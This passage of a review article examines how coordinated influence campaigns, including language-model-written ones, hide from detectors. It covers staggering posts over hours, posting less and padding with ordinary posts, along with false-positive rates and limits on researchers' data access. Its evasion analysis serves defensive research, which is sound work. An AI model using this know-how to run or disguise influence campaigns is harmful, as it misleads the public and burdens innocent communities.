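The same problem undermines the study's findings about wording. In 2016, tweets in the same cluster had nearly identical wording, mostly because they were retweets. In 2024, they had far fewer words in common. Tweets in one large 2024 cluster reported that Taylor Swift had endorsed Kamala Harris, an event that thousands of people and newsrooms would describe in different words with or without AI.

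Retweets make up 40% of the 2016 tweets but 0.01% of the 2024 ones, about 13 of 132,923. People still reshare posts on X, so whoever collected the 2024 tweets probably left out most retweets. Cho and Yoon acknowledge that differences in collection may have skewed the comparison.

A fair test would compare campaign accounts with ordinary accounts that discussed the same events in the same year, and record all the times with the same precision. If agents have changed the timing of campaigns' posts, the difference in timing between campaign and ordinary accounts should have changed too. Researchers have the data to make this comparison for 2016, but for 2026 they would need the posting times of the Iranian and Israeli accounts that Meta removed.

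## How can campaigns hide their timing, and what still finds them?

Researchers rarely know every member of a campaign that hides well, so they can't tell how much of it a detector missed. They can avoid this problem by inventing the campaign themselves. In TeleTwin, Antonakaki and Ioannidis invented a campaign, varied its disguise, and ran the same five detectors on each version.

### Planting a campaign in real data

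The background data consisted of 1,074,018 real messages that 195 public Telegram channels published in English and Russian between March and August 2025, about a fifth of them on the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. The researchers added 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to this data, without posting anything on Telegram.

A language model wrote everything the invented channels published. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day in response to that day's headlines. It also promoted the campaign's story, usually four times a day. All the stories were fictional. Some contained distinctive names, such as that of an invented relief group accused of diverting aid convoys. Others were vague rumours, such as a claim that a new humanitarian corridor would open.

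The researchers generated 20 versions of the campaign three times each and averaged the results. The channels posted identical text, paraphrased it, split the work between English and Russian, or retold the story in the voices they imitated. They posted either within five minutes of a set time or at scattered moments over six hours. Some versions included a link, some had only one campaign post a day, and some ran during the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war in June instead of two calm weeks in July.

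Each detector compared the channels in pairs and counted how often both of them:

- posted the same text within an hour
- posted the same link within an hour
- posted in the same two-minute interval, beyond what their activity levels predict
- posted similar wording within six hours
- posted something similar in meaning within six hours, in either language

The table shows each detector's AUC for some of the versions. The campaigns had ten channels and four campaign posts a day unless the table gives another number.

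| Campaign | Same text | Same link | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| The same, five channels, no link | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
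| The same, ten channels, during the war | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased vague story, over six hours, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague story in borrowed voices, over six hours, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

### Staggering

Across all the versions, the synchrony detector scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the campaign channels posted within five minutes of each other and 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours. Most of the scores for the six-hour spread were slightly below 0.5, so the campaign channels usually looked a little less synchronised than the real ones. Real channels often react to the same report at the same time, which may explain this.

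The earlier calculation of chance coincidences shows why the detector failed so completely. Two accounts that each post 24 times a day at random moments will share a two-minute interval about 11 times in 14 days, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Suppose four of each account's daily posts belong to a campaign, and each is paired with a post from the other account in the same five-minute window. Paired posts fall in the same two-minute interval about 35% of the time, which gives 4 × 14 × 0.35, or about 20, coincidences over 14 days. The total rises to about 30, which roughly one innocent pair in 400,000 would reach by chance.

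If the counterparts are scattered over six hours, each can fall into any of 180 two-minute intervals, and the expected number of coincidences over 14 days drops to 4 × 14/180, or about 0.3. Four ordinary posts a day from each account would produce the same number, because they form 16 pairs a day, each with a 1 in 720 chance of coinciding. If the campaign's four starting times are six hours apart, the timestamps therefore contain no excess coincidences, and more weeks of data wouldn't help.

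Comparing the meaning of posts still worked when campaigns staggered them, but this part of the test was easier than it looks. The detector compared posts up to six hours apart, and the researchers never spread posts over more than six hours. If a campaign had spread its posts over a day, many matching posts would have been too far apart for the detector to compare.

### Posting less and mixing in ordinary posts

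The detector for similar meaning had an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign that posted its story four times a day. When campaigns posted a vague story once a day, the AUC was still 0.94 for paraphrases and 0.87 for borrowed voices. But the ten highest-scoring channels included, on average, only one campaign channel for paraphrases and fewer than one for borrowed voices. With 195 real channels, an AUC of 0.94 means that about 12 of them score higher than a typical campaign channel, which is enough to fill the top ten.

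Much of the drop comes from the scoring formula. The detector measures the link between two channels by adjusting their number of matches for how much they post, as cosine similarity does. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest links. Suppose every campaign post matches its counterparts in the other campaign channels and nothing else. With four campaign posts and ten ordinary ones a day, two campaign channels have 56 matches in 14 days out of 196 posts each, which gives a link of 0.29 and a channel score of about 1.4. With one campaign post a day, the link is 14/154 and the score about 0.45. In one of the calm weeks, the median score of the real channels was 0.14, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44. Channels with four campaign posts a day therefore score well above the real ones, but those with one score about the same as the most repetitive real channels.

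Ordinary posts hide a campaign in the same way, because they increase the number the detector divides by. In their tests on real data, Antonakaki and Ioannidis always used ten ordinary posts a day. In a simulation described below, the campaign channels averaged 45.5. At that rate, by the same arithmetic, even four campaign posts a day would score only about 0.4. But if a campaign posts once a day instead of four times, its followers see its story 14 times in two weeks instead of 56.

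### News surges and human operators

A surge of real messages during major news hid the campaigns much less than staggering their posts or posting less did. On 13 June, the first day of the war, the real channels published 10,201 messages about the conflicts, about ten times the usual daily number that summer. The synchrony detector still scored 0.97 when the campaign's channels posted together. On a staggered campaign in borrowed voices, the detector for similar wording fell from 0.93 to 0.84. The detector for similar meaning still had an AUC of 1.00 on that campaign, although the average number of campaign channels in its top ten fell from ten to 8.7. A campaign that commented on the war itself, instead of telling an invented story, would probably have been harder to separate from the real channels.

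TeleTwin did not test human operators, because a model wrote every campaign post. People working from the same instructions at the same time can still post at similar times, so it is unclear how much harder they make a campaign to detect. Campaigns would also have to pay them, an expense that language models were meant to avoid.

### Which real channels the detectors flagged

Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared false alarms by setting each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the campaign channels. For campaigns that posted four times a day, the detector that looks for similar meaning flagged at most 0.3% of real channels, fewer than one in the whole collection. For the quietest campaign, written in borrowed voices, it flagged 16.6%. That is about 32 real channels for every eight campaign channels caught, so only one in five flagged channels would belong to the campaign.

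The errors were very uneven:

| Type of real channel | Flagged by similar meaning, quietest campaign |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Iranian-aligned | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

The detector for similar wording had a different bias. During the war it flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 56% of the intelligence aggregators, but only 8% of the Palestinian or Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so these percentages are rough. Still, a platform using either detector would burden some political communities far more than others, and which ones would depend on the detector. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the errors to channels whose output is repetitive, such as aggregators that relay the same news agencies and state-aligned outlets that repeat each other.

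The reported error rate is based on the assumption that every real channel is innocent, although nobody knows that all of them are. The paper cites research showing that Kremlin-related channels acted as a coordinated network during the war in Ukraine. Some of the pro-Russian "false alarms" may therefore be correct detections, and the true error rate may be lower.

### Every detector failed in a simulated network

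Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram, in which a language model imitated 100 real channels based on their posts from March to May 2025. Another 20 channels replayed the real posts of governments and state media. The model was not told to react to the June war, but in the first weeks of June the simulated channels' daily output about the conflicts still rose and fell much as the real channels' did, with a correlation of 0.93. On the first day of the war, however, the simulated channels' output only tripled, while the real channels' output rose more than tenfold.

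No detector could reliably find the campaigns in this network. The similar-meaning detector, which had been perfect on the louder campaigns in the real data, scored between 0.57 and 0.61. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it would also have had to wrongly flag 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels. The similar-wording detector did little better than chance, and the others did no better than chance.

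The main cause was that the simulated channels resembled each other, because one model wrote for all of them, mostly in response to the same official messages. Their median score for similarity of meaning was 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14. The campaign channels also published far more ordinary posts than in the first test. Judging by the arithmetic above, this alone would probably have hidden them fairly well, but the researchers did not test the two effects separately.

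When the researchers let a few simulated channels outside the campaign see its posts, 15 channels in each run with a paraphrased campaign restated the story in their own words. None did when no other channel could see the posts. The detector flagged 11 of those 15, compared with about half of the others, so it can mistake channels that pick up a campaign's story for members of the campaign.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real platforms could become harder to search for campaigns as more people write with language models. The simulation exaggerates this risk, because real people use many different models and react to many different things. Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detectors on simulated crowds to prepare for AI swarms. The simulation is stronger evidence against such tests, unless the simulated crowd is as varied as a real one.

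### Do real networks spread out their activity?

One large network on X became less synchronised. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) studied accounts that repost something, undo the repost and repost it again, which puts the post back in their followers' timelines. Its data include posts from April 2025 to March 2026 that X classified as Japanese and that belonged to cascades of at least 1,000 reactions.

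The researchers called an account a habitual repeater if it had repeatedly reposted at least 100 different posts. They found 84,804 posts that had at least three habitual repeaters and where habitual repeaters were at least half of all repeaters. Of the new posts of this kind in April 2025, 19.2% were mostly synchronised, meaning that at least half the accounts were in pairs that reposted within 60 seconds of each other more often than chance would predict. From October 2025 onwards, the share was between 3.1% and 4.8%.

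This looks like staggering, but the operators may simply have switched to a daily schedule, since the typical gap between one account's repeats moved from 18.9 hours towards 24 hours. Toya and colleagues did not follow individual accounts over time, so they treat a change of tactics by the same network as a hypothesis. About 98% of the repeat reposts in this group promoted posts written only in Chinese characters, which as far as the researchers could tell were mostly commercial spam rather than political content.

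More than half of the 84,804 posts had no minute-scale synchrony, but Toya and colleagues still found them by counting how often the same accounts appeared, whatever the time. Daily schedules can also be detected. Among accounts that had reposted the same post at least five times, 17.8% did so at nearly regular intervals, usually of about 24 hours. But the researchers had no list of known networks to check their rule against. Some of the posts it selected were Japanese political posts that a few accounts had each reposted a few times, and those accounts may just belong to enthusiasts.

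Campaigns that platforms have exposed seem to have done little to hide their timing. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) examined 26 of them in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*. For each pair of accounts that had acted on the same item, such as a post or hashtag, they measured the average time from one account's action to the other's next one, then compared it with the averages expected under four null models. One null model scattered each account's actions evenly over the period in which it was active, with no allowance for sleep. Another kept each account's usual hours, and another drew the times from everyone who had acted on the item, which allows for sudden popularity.

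The null models that ignored daily rhythms and news surges were the least realistic for ordinary accounts, yet they best separated campaign accounts from ordinary ones. With the best of these models, the researchers' method reached a median F1 score of 0.62 on reshares of the same post, compared with 0.39 for the best of 20 earlier methods. However, the researchers gave the method the number of campaign accounts to look for.

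They conclude that the accounts in these campaigns were not hiding among ordinary activity. They also point out that platforms may have caught these campaigns because they were poorly hidden, in which case the data is missing better-hidden ones. The data on ordinary accounts could also have contributed to this result, since it contains at most 100 posts from each account on the relevant dates.

Luceri and colleagues found a group of TikTok accounts that promoted the same website and used no hashtags, perhaps to avoid the platform's moderation. This removed hashtags as a sign of coordination, but the accounts still posted within five minutes of each other.

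### What staggering costs a campaign

Weber and Falzon argue that amplification needs accounts to act together in bursts, so accounts that act far apart in time are less useful for it. A topic that gets 1,000 posts in ten minutes may enter a platform's list of trends, but the same 1,000 posts spread over a day may not. Elmas and colleagues (2021), cited by Toya and colleagues, describe bots that briefly post together to create a false trend and then delete everything.

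If this is right, a campaign must choose between visibility and concealment. But Weber and Falzon did not measure how much reach a staggered campaign loses. The loss may be small, since Schlessinger and colleagues (2023), also cited by Toya and colleagues, estimate that trending causes only a modest number of additional posts. The loss also depends on the platform. Telegram channels send posts directly to their subscribers, whether or not other channels post at the same moment. A campaign that replies to politicians or places articles in newspapers loses even less reach.

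### Looking over longer periods

Panayiotou and colleagues found in tests that longer time windows reveal slower campaigns but also include more ordinary users. The fading weights in the earlier paper by Iannucci and colleagues have the same trade-off, because weights that fade more slowly also count more coincidences between unrelated users.

Longer time windows help mainly when accounts act on the same object, such as by resharing one post. With timestamps alone, two accounts that each post 24 times a day would both post in nearly every six-hour window, whether or not they were coordinated. A campaign that writes new posts instead of resharing leaves no common object to compare.

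*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* also estimates how weak a signal can become before nobody can find it. Iannucci and colleagues turn the p-value p of each pair of accounts into a score, −ln p − 1. The average score is 0 for unrelated accounts and some higher number μ for campaign accounts. For a campaign of k accounts among n, with k below roughly √(2n), a fast method can detect the campaign if μ is above

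√n / (k − 1).

Below a second limit, about √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) for small campaigns, no method is reliable, however much computing power it uses. For any method, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing the campaign add up to at least 34%.

Suppose a campaign has 100 accounts among 10,000. The fast method needs μ to be about 1.0, which means half of the campaign's pairs have p-values below 0.25, compared with 0.5 for unrelated pairs. The second limit is about 0.31, where half of the pairs have p-values below 0.40. So a campaign of this size can be detectable even if hardly any single pair looks suspicious. With only 20 accounts, the fast method needs μ to be about 5.3, and half of the pairs must have p-values below roughly 0.013. Between the two limits, searching every possible group might work, but there are far too many groups to check.

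These limits assume that all campaign pairs are equally coordinated, that the scores of different pairs are independent, and that every pair acted on at least one common item. Real data violate all three assumptions, so the limits are only a rough guide. They also don't help detect the staggered Telegram posts above, which have no excess coincidences. For those posts, μ is 0 in any test based only on how often accounts post at the same time.

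### Joining timing with other evidence

If a campaign hides one signal, a detector can use others. In theory, combining M independent kinds of evidence of equal strength lowers both limits by a factor of √M. With seven such kinds of action, the μ required for the 100-account campaign would fall from 1.0 to 0.38.

The gain was smaller when Iannucci and colleagues tried this on the 26 campaigns. A typical pair of accounts acted together in only about 1.3 of the seven ways, and different members of a campaign used different kinds of action. Every campaign that was easy to detect in the combined data was already easy to detect from one kind of action. When they pooled the p-values, campaign accounts typically made up only 4% to 22% of the groups their method returned, depending on the null model. These groups were 1.5 to 3.8 times as synchronised as the campaign accounts, so some ordinary users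 act together more than campaigns do.

Combining timing with meaning seems more promising, because a language model can change a message's wording more easily than its point. TeleTwin's detector for similar meaning already does this in a simple way, by ignoring similar posts that are more than six hours apart. Its results are the best test of the idea on staggered, AI-written posts, but they hold only for campaigns that post often. Cho and Yoon also combined timing with meaning, as did Liu and colleagues, but neither group tested campaigns designed to evade detection.

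*Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) combines four signals in one score: how bursty a channel's posting is, how similar its posts are in meaning, how little its vocabulary varies, and how many phrases it shares with other channels. The study applied the score to 353,223 posts and comments from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities, covering six periods of political news. IntelSlava, a pro-Russian aggregator, ranked first in four of the six periods.

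The score needs to be tested on known campaigns before anyone can use it as evidence. IntelSlava is also one of the six channels from which the same researchers began collecting the TeleTwin data, and in that study they count every real channel as organic. The channel can't be both a model of coordination and organic, and neither study has independent evidence about who runs it. News aggregators naturally post in bursts and repeat the same sources, so the score may be detecting aggregators rather than coordination.

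The score also depends on language. Rybar, another pro-Russian channel, ranked last in all six periods even though its posts were very similar in meaning. It writes in Russian, so it shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels and its vocabulary looked more varied. A campaign could lower its score by working in two languages, but TeleTwin's detector, which looks for similar meaning, found campaigns that mixed English and Russian as easily as other campaigns.

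### Retraining the detector

A detector can also be trained on disguised timing. The clearest experiment comes from a neighbouring field. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a website could tell which AI model was operating a visitor's browser. While 14 models completed tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, a script in the page recorded their clicks, scrolls and key presses, and when each occurred. A classifier trained on these records identified the models well, with F1 scores above 0.70 for most models on every set of tasks and up to 0.96 for the easiest. It relied mostly on timing, such as how long a model paused before acting and how much its pauses varied.

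The researchers then added random delays between the actions. The classifier's scores dropped sharply, and further as the delays grew. But a new classifier trained on records with delays recovered most of the loss on all four sets of tasks. It relied less on the pauses and more on what the models did, such as where on the page they clicked and how often they followed links.

The researchers also tried to disguise the models by telling them all to follow the same browsing procedure. On one set of shopping tasks, this lowered the original classifier's average F1 score from 0.917 to 0.443, but retraining on records of the new behaviour raised it to 0.955.

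This is encouraging for defenders, but recognising a model in a browser is easier than finding a campaign. Lugoloobi and colleagues controlled the models and the delays, so they could produce as many labelled examples of the disguised behaviour as they needed. A platform has no labelled examples from a campaign it hasn't found. The classifier was also much weaker at detecting a model that was missing from its training data, with an AUC often not far above 0.60. When the researchers changed the software that connects the models to the browser, the classifier did little better than chance until they trained it on records from both programs.

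A platform could instead create its own staggered campaigns, insert them into real data as TeleTwin did, and train a detector on the result. By the calculation above, coincidences between posts would not help the retrained detector. It would have to rely more on what the accounts say and share, as the browser classifier came to rely more on clicks and links. Neither TeleTwin nor the browser study tried this.

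## How often would these methods accuse the innocent, and who can check them?

Loosening a detector so that it catches slow or staggered campaigns also makes it flag more innocent people. The number depends on how often ordinary groups behave like campaigns and how rare campaigns are.

### Ordinary groups that look coordinated

People coordinate online for many legitimate reasons. Mannocci and colleagues mention protests, boycotts, social movements and the messages that democratic institutions send together in an emergency. Fans who agree to post a hashtag at the hour an album comes out are coordinating too.

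Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier to distinguish influence campaigns from four legitimate Twitter communities: the US Congress, the UK Parliament, academics and professionals in computer security, and a random set of accounts. They examined the ten days on which it most often mistook a legitimate community for a campaign. Public events caused the errors on three of those days. Congress was reacting, on separate days in February 2019, to the State of the Union address and the president's declaration of a national emergency, and Parliament was marking Remembrance Sunday. The other seven days had little coordinated activity, and the researchers found no event to explain the errors.

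Protesters cause the same problem. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) describes a community of activists who coordinated so closely that an earlier technique would have classed them as malicious. According to the paper, the same technique would have wrongly cleared a community with the second-lowest degree of coordination. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* notes that researchers are good at finding coordination but have had only limited success in telling whether it is authentic.

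Scheduling tools make strangers post at the same time. Suppose two shops each schedule four posts a day, always on the hour, at nine possible times from 9:00 to 17:00. They will post in the same minute about 18 times in ten working days, compared with an expected 0.3 or so if they picked random minutes in the same part of the day. Shared software can also mislead methods that link apps used by the same accounts. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, one of the groups that Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) found this way joined a set of Turkish apps to a set of Russian ones. The two sets had no users in common and were connected only because some users of each also used Hootsuite, a commercial scheduling service.

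News outlets and aggregators react to the same events, often from the same sources. In their cross-platform study, Tian and Rizoiu examined 23 Telegram channels that drew on overlapping sources, many of them Iranian. They counted the group's original posts in each ten-minute interval and measured how much the count varied. They then shifted each channel's history by a random number of whole weeks, which keeps its weekly routine but breaks any link with the other channels, and measured the variation again. The ratio of the original variation to the shifted variation is 1 if the channels post together no more than their routines imply. It was 1.48 for these channels, compared with an average of 1.11 for sets of political channels that posted about as much.

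The shifted histories don't account for news. In the hours after Iran's missile attack of 13 April 2024, the 23 channels posted at 13.5 times their usual rate, compared with 3.8 times for political channels in general. With one-minute intervals, the ratio fell from 1.48 to 1.10, so the channels mostly posted within a few minutes of each other rather than at the same instant. Tian and Rizoiu think this suggests a common feed. Nobody has established who runs these channels, and newsrooms that watch one another would produce the same pattern.

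Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether channels post together more often with members of their own group than with similar outsiders. The ratio was only about 1.08 in two groups built around Yemeni conflict media and Iranian news agencies, which is what a shared news environment would produce. It was 1.20 for a group of channels advertising cryptocurrencies and 1.81 for a group whose channels promoted each other. This test seems a good way to separate people reacting to one event from people with a private arrangement, but it doesn't show whether the arrangement is deceptive.

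On Telegram, their detector for single accounts, which relies on posting hours and working days, wrongly flagged 67% of 91 channels with the platform's verification badge, but flagged only 43.5% of the 23 channels. On Reddit, the ordinary accounts it wrongly flagged had a median weekday-to-weekend activity ratio of 4.0, compared with 1.1 for those it cleared, so it was apparently picking out people who post from work.

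Some innocent people behave like part of a campaign because it has recruited them. On 21 May 2016, protesters and counter-protesters faced each other outside an Islamic centre in Houston. The Internet Research Agency had summoned them through two Facebook pages it ran. A detector that linked accounts promoting the same event could have flagged these real protesters together with the operators. TeleTwin's detector made a similar mistake with channels that had picked up the planted story.

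It is much harder to find out how often platforms remove innocent groups. X named none of the 200,000 accounts it removed in August 2026, so outsiders can't check whether ordinary users were among them. Removing a genuine group also isn't always a mistake under a platform's rules. Mannocci and colleagues quote a 2021 Facebook definition of "coordinated social harm" that covers networks of mostly authentic users who organise to break its policies. Twitter adopted a similar category the same year that doesn't require any users to be fake.

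### The base rate

Suppose a platform has a million active accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a campaign. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 800 campaign accounts and 9,990 innocent ones. Only 800 of the 10,790 flagged accounts would belong to the campaign, a precision of about 7%.

In general, if π is the share of accounts that belong to a campaign, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

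precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When campaign accounts are rare, precision depends mostly on f. Improving recall from 80% to 100% in this example would raise precision only from 7% to 9%, while reducing f changes it enormously:

| False-positive rate | Campaign accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
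| 0.01% | 800 | 100 | 89% |

Few studies test a detector at these low rates, and those that do often find that recall falls sharply. Tian and Rizoiu's detector uses posting hours and working days. When set to flag 5% of ordinary Reddit accounts, it caught 49% or 74% of the Russian ones, depending on the type of classifier. When set to flag 1%, it caught 9% or 47%. Among the million accounts, the 1% setting would flag 90 or 470 members of the campaign along with the 9,990 innocent people.

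The cut-off also has to suit the platform. When Tian and Rizoiu applied a cut-off they had chosen on Reddit to Twitter, it flagged 99% of ordinary accounts. This problem doesn't show up in an AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off.

Many papers report F1 on samples with equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, which hides the problem further. On such a sample, a detector that flags everybody has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. The detector based on shared hashtags got exactly that F1 on nine of the 32 campaigns that Ariyarathne and colleagues tested.

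Their synchrony detector had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.95. For a balanced sample, that means it flagged about 53% of the ordinary accounts. On the million accounts, it would flag roughly 534,000 innocent people to catch 950 members of the campaign. Its results varied between campaigns, from an F1 of 0.50 on one Russian campaign to 0.98 on a Chinese one.

### Repetition, groups and human review

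The obvious remedy is to require more evidence, such as several co-actions between the same two accounts. This greatly reduces accidental links. Suppose two strangers who follow the same subject reshare the same post within a minute of each other once every two months on average. In any month, the chance that they do this at least once is 39%, but the chance that they do it five or more times is about 1 in 5,800. Even so, 1,000 such people form 499,500 pairs, so a rule requiring five matches in a month would still link about 86 pairs by chance. A rule requiring ten would link almost none.

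Requiring repeated matches doesn't protect people who have a lasting reason to act together. Suppose a singer posts 30 times in a month, and each of her keenest fans reshares half of her posts within the first minute. Any two of these fans will share about 7.5 of the same posts on average, and about 90% of pairs will share at least five, which makes them as consistent as a campaign would be.

The same difficulty arises if investigators accuse only accounts that the detector flags in two separate weeks. This would cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% if the detector's errors were independent. But if half of its errors come from accounts that look coordinated every week, such as aggregators and office workers, those 4,995 accounts would be flagged both times.

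| Rule | Campaign accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged once | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Flagged in both weeks, errors independent | 640 | 100 | 86% |
| Flagged in both weeks, half of errors permanent | 640 | 5,020 | 11% |
| The same, then human review | 576 | 502 | 53% |

The last row assumes that reviewers clear 90% of the innocent accounts and confirm 90% of the guilty ones. That is probably generous for reviewers who see only public posts, because an aggregator that the software wrongly flagged may look coordinated to them too. A platform's own staff can also check devices and logins, which are independent evidence. Reviewing the 10,790 accounts in the first row at ten minutes each would take one person about a year of full-time work.

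Judging whole groups instead of single accounts doesn't change the base rate. Suppose the million accounts form 10,000 groups of 100, and the campaign fills ten of them. A detector that flags 80% of campaign groups and 1% of ordinary ones would flag eight campaign groups and about 100 innocent ones. Precision would still be about 7%, and each false positive would accuse 100 people.

Groups provide more evidence, so a detector can in principle have a lower false-positive rate for them. If each innocent member had an independent 1% chance of looking suspicious, a rule requiring five suspicious members out of 20 would almost never accuse an innocent group. But members of real groups aren't independent. For example, members of Congress all start posting about the same speech when the president addresses them.

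### Grading detectors on campaigns already caught

All the published scores depend on labelled accounts. The main public source of labels is *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024), which covers 26 campaigns that one platform exposed and attributed to 16 state actors. It also includes more than 13 million posts by about 303,000 other accounts for comparison. Panayiotou and colleagues, Ariyarathne and colleagues, and Pote and colleagues all used this collection, so their results are not independent.

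To find comparison accounts, Seckin and colleagues listed every hashtag that a campaign's accounts had used and the dates they used it. They then searched for other accounts that had used the same hashtag on the same date, and collected up to 100 of each account's posts from that day. The comparison accounts were therefore discussing similar subjects at the same time, which makes them a much better comparison than random users. But in the median campaign, they covered only 31% of the campaign's hashtags and 44% of the days on which it posted.

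The collection includes the full history of each campaign account, which sometimes spans many years. The 29 accounts of the Qatar campaign have about 7,600 posts each, while the 19,481 comparison accounts have about 41 each. This is a particular problem for timing methods, because a detector that measures rhythm over several weeks could separate the two sets merely by the length of their records. Seckin and colleagues suggest that researchers choose accounts with matching periods of activity.

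The labels are imperfect in both directions. Some campaign accounts may once have belonged to other people, and the collection includes what those accounts posted before the operators took them over. Seckin and colleagues expect some undetected spammers among the comparison accounts. For instance, if a campaign had used the hashtag #crypto, the search for comparison accounts would also collect accounts run by a cryptocurrency spammer. A detector that correctly flagged those accounts would score lower because they would count as false positives. Such cases are inevitable because Twitter's definition of an information operation covered only manipulation that the company could attribute to a government or a state-linked actor.

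Undetected campaigns cause a larger distortion. Suppose 100 campaigns are active and a platform finds 60 of them, all because their accounts post in synchrony. A synchrony detector that catches 54 of these 60 will have a published recall of 90%. If the other 40 campaigns stagger their posts and the detector misses them, its true recall is 54%, but the labelled data would not show this because it leaves out those 40.

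The data are also old. The latest posts in the collection date from 2020, before language models were in wide use, so a detector can do well on all 26 campaigns without being tested on one that a language model wrote.

### Tests on unfamiliar campaigns

The Transformer Hawkes study tested its model only on campaigns that also appeared in the training data. Other researchers have tested their detectors on new campaigns.

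Vargas and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, using ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states. They built five networks for each day, linking accounts that had tweeted the same text, retweeted the same tweet, or used the same hashtag, link or mention within one minute of each other. A sixth network recorded retweets within the community, with no time limit. They calculated seven statistics for each network, including its size and the average number of links per account, and gave all 42 to a classifier that labelled the whole community as a campaign or not.

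The classifier reached an F1 of 0.98 on later activity by campaigns it had been trained on. On campaigns and communities it had not been trained on, the best version reached 0.71, with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.88. That version was trained on five campaigns for every 15 legitimate examples. With two campaigns for every 18 legitimate examples, F1 was 0.40 and precision was 0.28. These figures correspond to mistaking legitimate communities for campaigns roughly 20% to 30% of the time. The researchers concluded that the classifier would flag too much harmless activity to be practical.

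*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports the same kind of drop six years later. Detectors that used a campaign's text, the way its posts spread, or both averaged an F1 between 0.84 and 0.92 on the state actor they had trained on. On a different actor, they averaged between 0.52 and 0.55, and guessing would give about 0.5. All the data came from old archives, so no operator had adapted to the detectors.

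Training on more varied behaviour helped. Tian and Rizoiu built simulated campaign accounts that chose the emotion, type and timing of each post, and trained them against detectors. A detector trained on the resulting behaviour scored 0.81 on unfamiliar actors, compared with 0.62 for a similar one trained only on the 12 archived campaigns. An existing method that combines text with links between accounts scored 0.79, and the new detector's lead over it is within the variation between runs.

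The gain was largest on campaigns unlike those in the archive. At a 10% false-positive rate, recall on accounts run by Russian military intelligence rose from 42% to 73%. These accounts had posted 87% of their tweets through Twitter's own website or web app, not a scheduling tool, and only 14% were retweets. They did little of the fast resharing that the detectors had learned to associate with campaigns. At these error rates, even the improved detector would flag 99,900 innocent people among the million accounts while finding 730 members of the campaign.

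Pote and colleagues used no training data, so every campaign was new to their method. They looked for accounts that used the same hashtags or URLs, retweeted the same users or posts, or posted in the same 30-minute intervals. For each of these five signals, they shuffled the data 1,000 times, keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity fixed, and discarded connections between accounts that chance could explain. An account's score was the largest number of signals connecting it to any one other account. Across 26 campaigns, the median AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. Adding a sixth signal, the app each account posted from, raised the median to 0.64.

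*Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (2024) reports much better results. A detector trained on a single Russian campaign found 24,247 of the 25,667 accounts (94%) in all the other campaigns. It wrongly flagged 11 of 629 ordinary accounts, and most versions trained on other campaigns flagged none.

If the detector can do this, it contradicts the idea that campaigns have little in common. But 629 accounts are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Eleven errors are a rate of 1.7%, which would mean about 17,500 innocent people wrongly flagged among the million accounts and a precision of about 5%. Even zero errors in 629 are compatible with a true rate of almost 0.5%, or nearly 4,800 people. According to Seckin and colleagues, the features included the apps that accounts posted from, so the detector's performance can't be attributed to timing alone. Outsiders can no longer obtain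 this feature from X.

### Who can run the checks now

Most of the evidence in this field exists because Twitter once let researchers collect its data. According to Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026), X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024. Pote and colleagues add that X no longer provides Twitter's archive of exposed campaigns, charges extremely high prices for access to its data, and no longer reveals which app produced a post.

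Some older datasets became useless as a result, because researchers often published only the identification numbers of posts, and anyone who wanted the posts had to request them from Twitter. Seckin and colleagues avoided this by publishing the posts, with usernames and account numbers replaced by codes. The codes protect people's privacy, but they also prevent anyone from looking up a wrongly flagged account and asking its owner what happened.

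Most new research access to platform data depends on the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 40 requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users to give researchers data. It covers about 25 services, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Weller called Article 40 helpful but not a perfect solution.

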